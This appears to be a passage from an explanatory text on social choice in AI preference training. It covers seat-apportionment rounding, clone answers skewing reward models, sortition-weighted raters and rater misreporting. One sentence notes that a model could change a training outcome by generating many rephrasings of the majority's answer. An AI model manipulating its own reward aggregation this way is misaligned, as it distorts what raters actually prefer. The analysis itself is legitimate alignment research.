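The partners still have to share what they gain. If they divide their joint seats by the same divisor method, Janson expects each to gain in proportion to its size, though without a rigorous proof. A count over slates of one to twenty in the survey is consistent with this, with C gaining 0.225 of an answer and D gaining 0.15. D would gain less from joining B (0.12) or A (0.03), so the smallest partner is the best one, unless it is too small to contribute anything. On the slate of four, however, the pair has only one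 answer, which goes to C as the larger partner, so D's supporters still have none. Unlike parties in a parliamentary alliance, groups merged under a heading on a developer's list cannot negotiate a different split.

Splitting or merging can have a large effect on seat totals when seats are rounded separately in many districts. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) examines the 2023 Polish election, in which three opposition parties considered a joint list but ran separately. They won 157, 65 and 26 seats, or 248 in total. In the paper's simulation, which assumes that all their voters would have accepted a joint list, they win 265. The paper divides these seats according to how much each party adds to the possible alliances, which gives 160, 72 and 33. The smallest party gains seven seats and the largest only three, so this method favours small partners much more than dividing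 the gain proportionally would.

A developer who can't tell whether two views are really the same therefore has a reason to choose Sainte-Laguë's or Hamilton's method. A lottery that gives each group its quota on average is even safer. A merged group's quota is the sum of the two original quotas, so merging doesn't change the expected number of answers the two groups get in total, however long the slate is.

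The training formula implies that preference training rewards merging far more than D'Hondt does. Suppose three answers have 40, 30 and 30 per cent support. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the two smaller ones together appear in 10 per cent of replies. If their supporters would all accept one joint answer, it would have 60 per cent support and appear in 98 per cent of replies.

### Near-duplicate answers in the training data

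Splitting an answer is different from splitting its supporters. A rater who prefers an answer to its rivals will usually prefer a paraphrase of it too, so a near-duplicate, or *clone*, takes no support away from the original. Instead, it affects the result by changing what the other answers compete against.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model's Borda ranking reflects how often each answer beats the competitors it meets. If many of the competitors express the same view, contests against that view count for more. This is likely because language models write most of the answers that raters compare, and their output mostly repeats a few ideas in different wordings. Developers can remove exact copies easily, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

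Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three types of rater, who make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population and rank three answers X, Y, Z; Z, X, Y; and Y, Z, X. The raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, especially when the two are close. X then beats Y in 64 per cent of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64 per cent and Z beats X in 55 per cent. The average win rates, with each answer counted as tying with itself and its copy, are:

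| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 53.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| With a copy of Z | 51.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |

Duplicating Z makes Y the winner, although no rater has changed their mind. The duplicate hardly helps Z, but it helps Y, which usually beats Z and is now compared with it twice as often.

A view can also gain when copies of it are added. In the full rankings assumed earlier for the survey, B has the highest Borda score but loses to A head to head, so each extra copy of A lowers B's average. With twelve extra copies, A overtakes B. A model could therefore change the outcome just by rephrasing the majority's answer many times.

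Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not *robust to approximate clones*. Under a robust method, adding an answer very close to an existing one gives the two almost the same reward and barely changes the other rewards. To fix this, they weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights.

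In their example, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer very near the third corner changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third and fourth answers share the remaining 0.42, so the new answer takes most of its weight from the one it resembles. In the example with X, Y and Z, splitting Z's weight between its two copies restores the original averages, and X wins again.

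Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added clones, descriptions about art did. The weighted version gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without clones. The test used one prompt and no human raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

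The proof also assumes that each rater likes answers that are close together in the chosen space about equally. A measure of similarity that placed "raise the minimum wage" next to "lower the minimum wage" would break that assumption and make two opposed views share one weight. The theory also requires many comparisons of every pair of answers, but in real data each answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar answers first, but then the developer again has to decide which answers belong together.

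### Which people supply the shares?

Even with a perfect list of views, the shares depend on who the raters are. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, address this with *sortition*, a method used for citizens' assemblies that chooses a panel by lot, here with quotas for groups such as age bands. Many panels can satisfy the quotas, so the lottery is designed to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

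Their method, DemPO, uses the lottery in two ways. The *Hard Panel* version draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The *Soft Panel* version keeps all the raters and weights each by the chance of selection. Let w_i be that chance for rater i, and L_i the average training loss on that rater's comparisons. A panel of k people has a loss of 1/k times the sum of its members' L_i. Averaged over the lottery, this is

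(1/k) Σ w_i·L_i

over all raters, which is the Soft Panel's loss. Because L_i is an average, someone who rated a hundred replies counts no more than someone who rated ten.

Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy them had 145 members. They then trained Llama models with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. The score below is the average number of the other four models that a model beat, for the largest size, with 8 billion parameters:

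| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model won 61.8 per cent of direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters, and the Soft Panel model won 52.0 per cent. The models ranked in the same order at 1 and 3 billion parameters.

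The Soft Panel result is the better guide to what representative weighting achieves, and the effect is small. Both versions have the same target on average, so representativeness alone doesn't explain why the Hard Panel did so much better. Repetition may be one reason. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training went through the Hard Panel's comparisons about twenty times and the full dataset only twice. Sana and colleagues shortened the Hard Panel's training until the model had changed as much as the others. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the shortened training still went through the panel's comparisons about twelve times. They also drew only one panel. An unrepresentative panel of 145 raters would have been a useful control.

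The quotas don't guarantee American opinions either. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Sana and colleagues also accept that demographic categories are imperfect proxies for values. A panel with the right proportion of every age group and religion can still have too many or too few people who want a universal basic income.

Using representative raters corrects the shares that go into training, but training still exaggerates the majority. At the experiment's β of 0.1, the optimal policy with a neutral reference model would produce A almost every time, whether 70 or 55 per cent of raters preferred it.

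### Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

Groups can merge without a developer's help. On D'Hondt's slate of four, D's supporters get nothing if they answer honestly. If they all name C instead, C has 25 per cent and takes the third of A's places. They prefer C to A in the full rankings assumed earlier, so they gain by misreporting. Kim and colleagues' training rule kept gains from misreporting small in their film test, but rounding can create such gains even under a rule that otherwise prevents them.

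*Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies this problem when each person proposes a complete division of a budget, or here of a slate. A rule is *truthful* if nobody can bring the result closer to their own proposal by misreporting it, where distance is the sum of the gaps over all answers. Averaging the proposals isn't truthful, because someone who wants more of A than the average gives can raise the average by asking for more than they want.

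The Independent Markets rule avoids this by using medians. A person whose proposal for A is already above the median can't raise the median by asking for more. The answers' medians may not add up to the length of the slate, so the rule adds artificial votes, called phantoms, when it calculates each median. The phantoms start at zero and rise together until the medians add up to that length. No one can gain by misreporting what they want, as long as the result can contain fractions.

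One of Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues' examples has four people and a slate of two. Everyone wants one answer for A. The first and fourth people want the other for B, the second wants it for C and the third for D. The fourth person can either report this honestly or ask for two answers for B:

| Fourth person's report | Result before rounding | Distance | After D'Hondt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
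| Honest: (1,1,0,0) | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.00 | (2,0,0,0) | 2 |
| False: (0,2,0,0) | (0.86, 0.57, 0.29, 0.29) | 1.14 | (1,1,0,0) | 0 |

Before rounding, the false report makes the result slightly worse for the fourth person. But it also moves B ahead of A in the contest for the second place, so B gets that place after rounding. Truthfulness only ensures that a false report cannot bring the result before rounding closer to the person's true preference. Rounding does not preserve distances, so a result that is slightly further away can round to a much better one.

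Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that Independent Markets is no longer truthful when its results are rounded with Hamilton's method, Balinski and Young's quota method or a divisor method with a constant rounding point above 0. For D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë, the proof assumes that ties go to the answer with the larger amount before rounding, as in the example.

A different truthful rule, which minimises the total distance to everyone's proposals, does remain truthful with Hamilton's method if ties are broken in a fixed order. When all the proposals are whole numbers, every fractional amount this rule produces is the same, so the fixed order alone determines which answers are rounded up. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues also build rounding into the median rules by moving the phantoms one whole step at a time, separately for each answer. Every rule of this type is truthful, and some also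 satisfy the quota rule when each person wants to give the whole slate to a single answer.

Stronger guarantees for minorities conflict with truthfulness. No rule that treats all people alike can be truthful and always satisfy even basic justified representation. A computer search found this conflict in the case of three people, four answers and three places. When people may propose fractions but the slate must contain whole answers, the only truthful rules that can produce every possible slate follow one person's wishes and ignore everyone else's.

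A developer can limit what people gain from false reports by rounding each proposal first and then applying a truthful whole-number rule. A false report can then reduce a person's distance from the result by at most the number of different answers available. With four answers, the limit is a distance of four, or two misplaced answers. That matters a great deal on a slate of five but hardly at all over a thousand replies.
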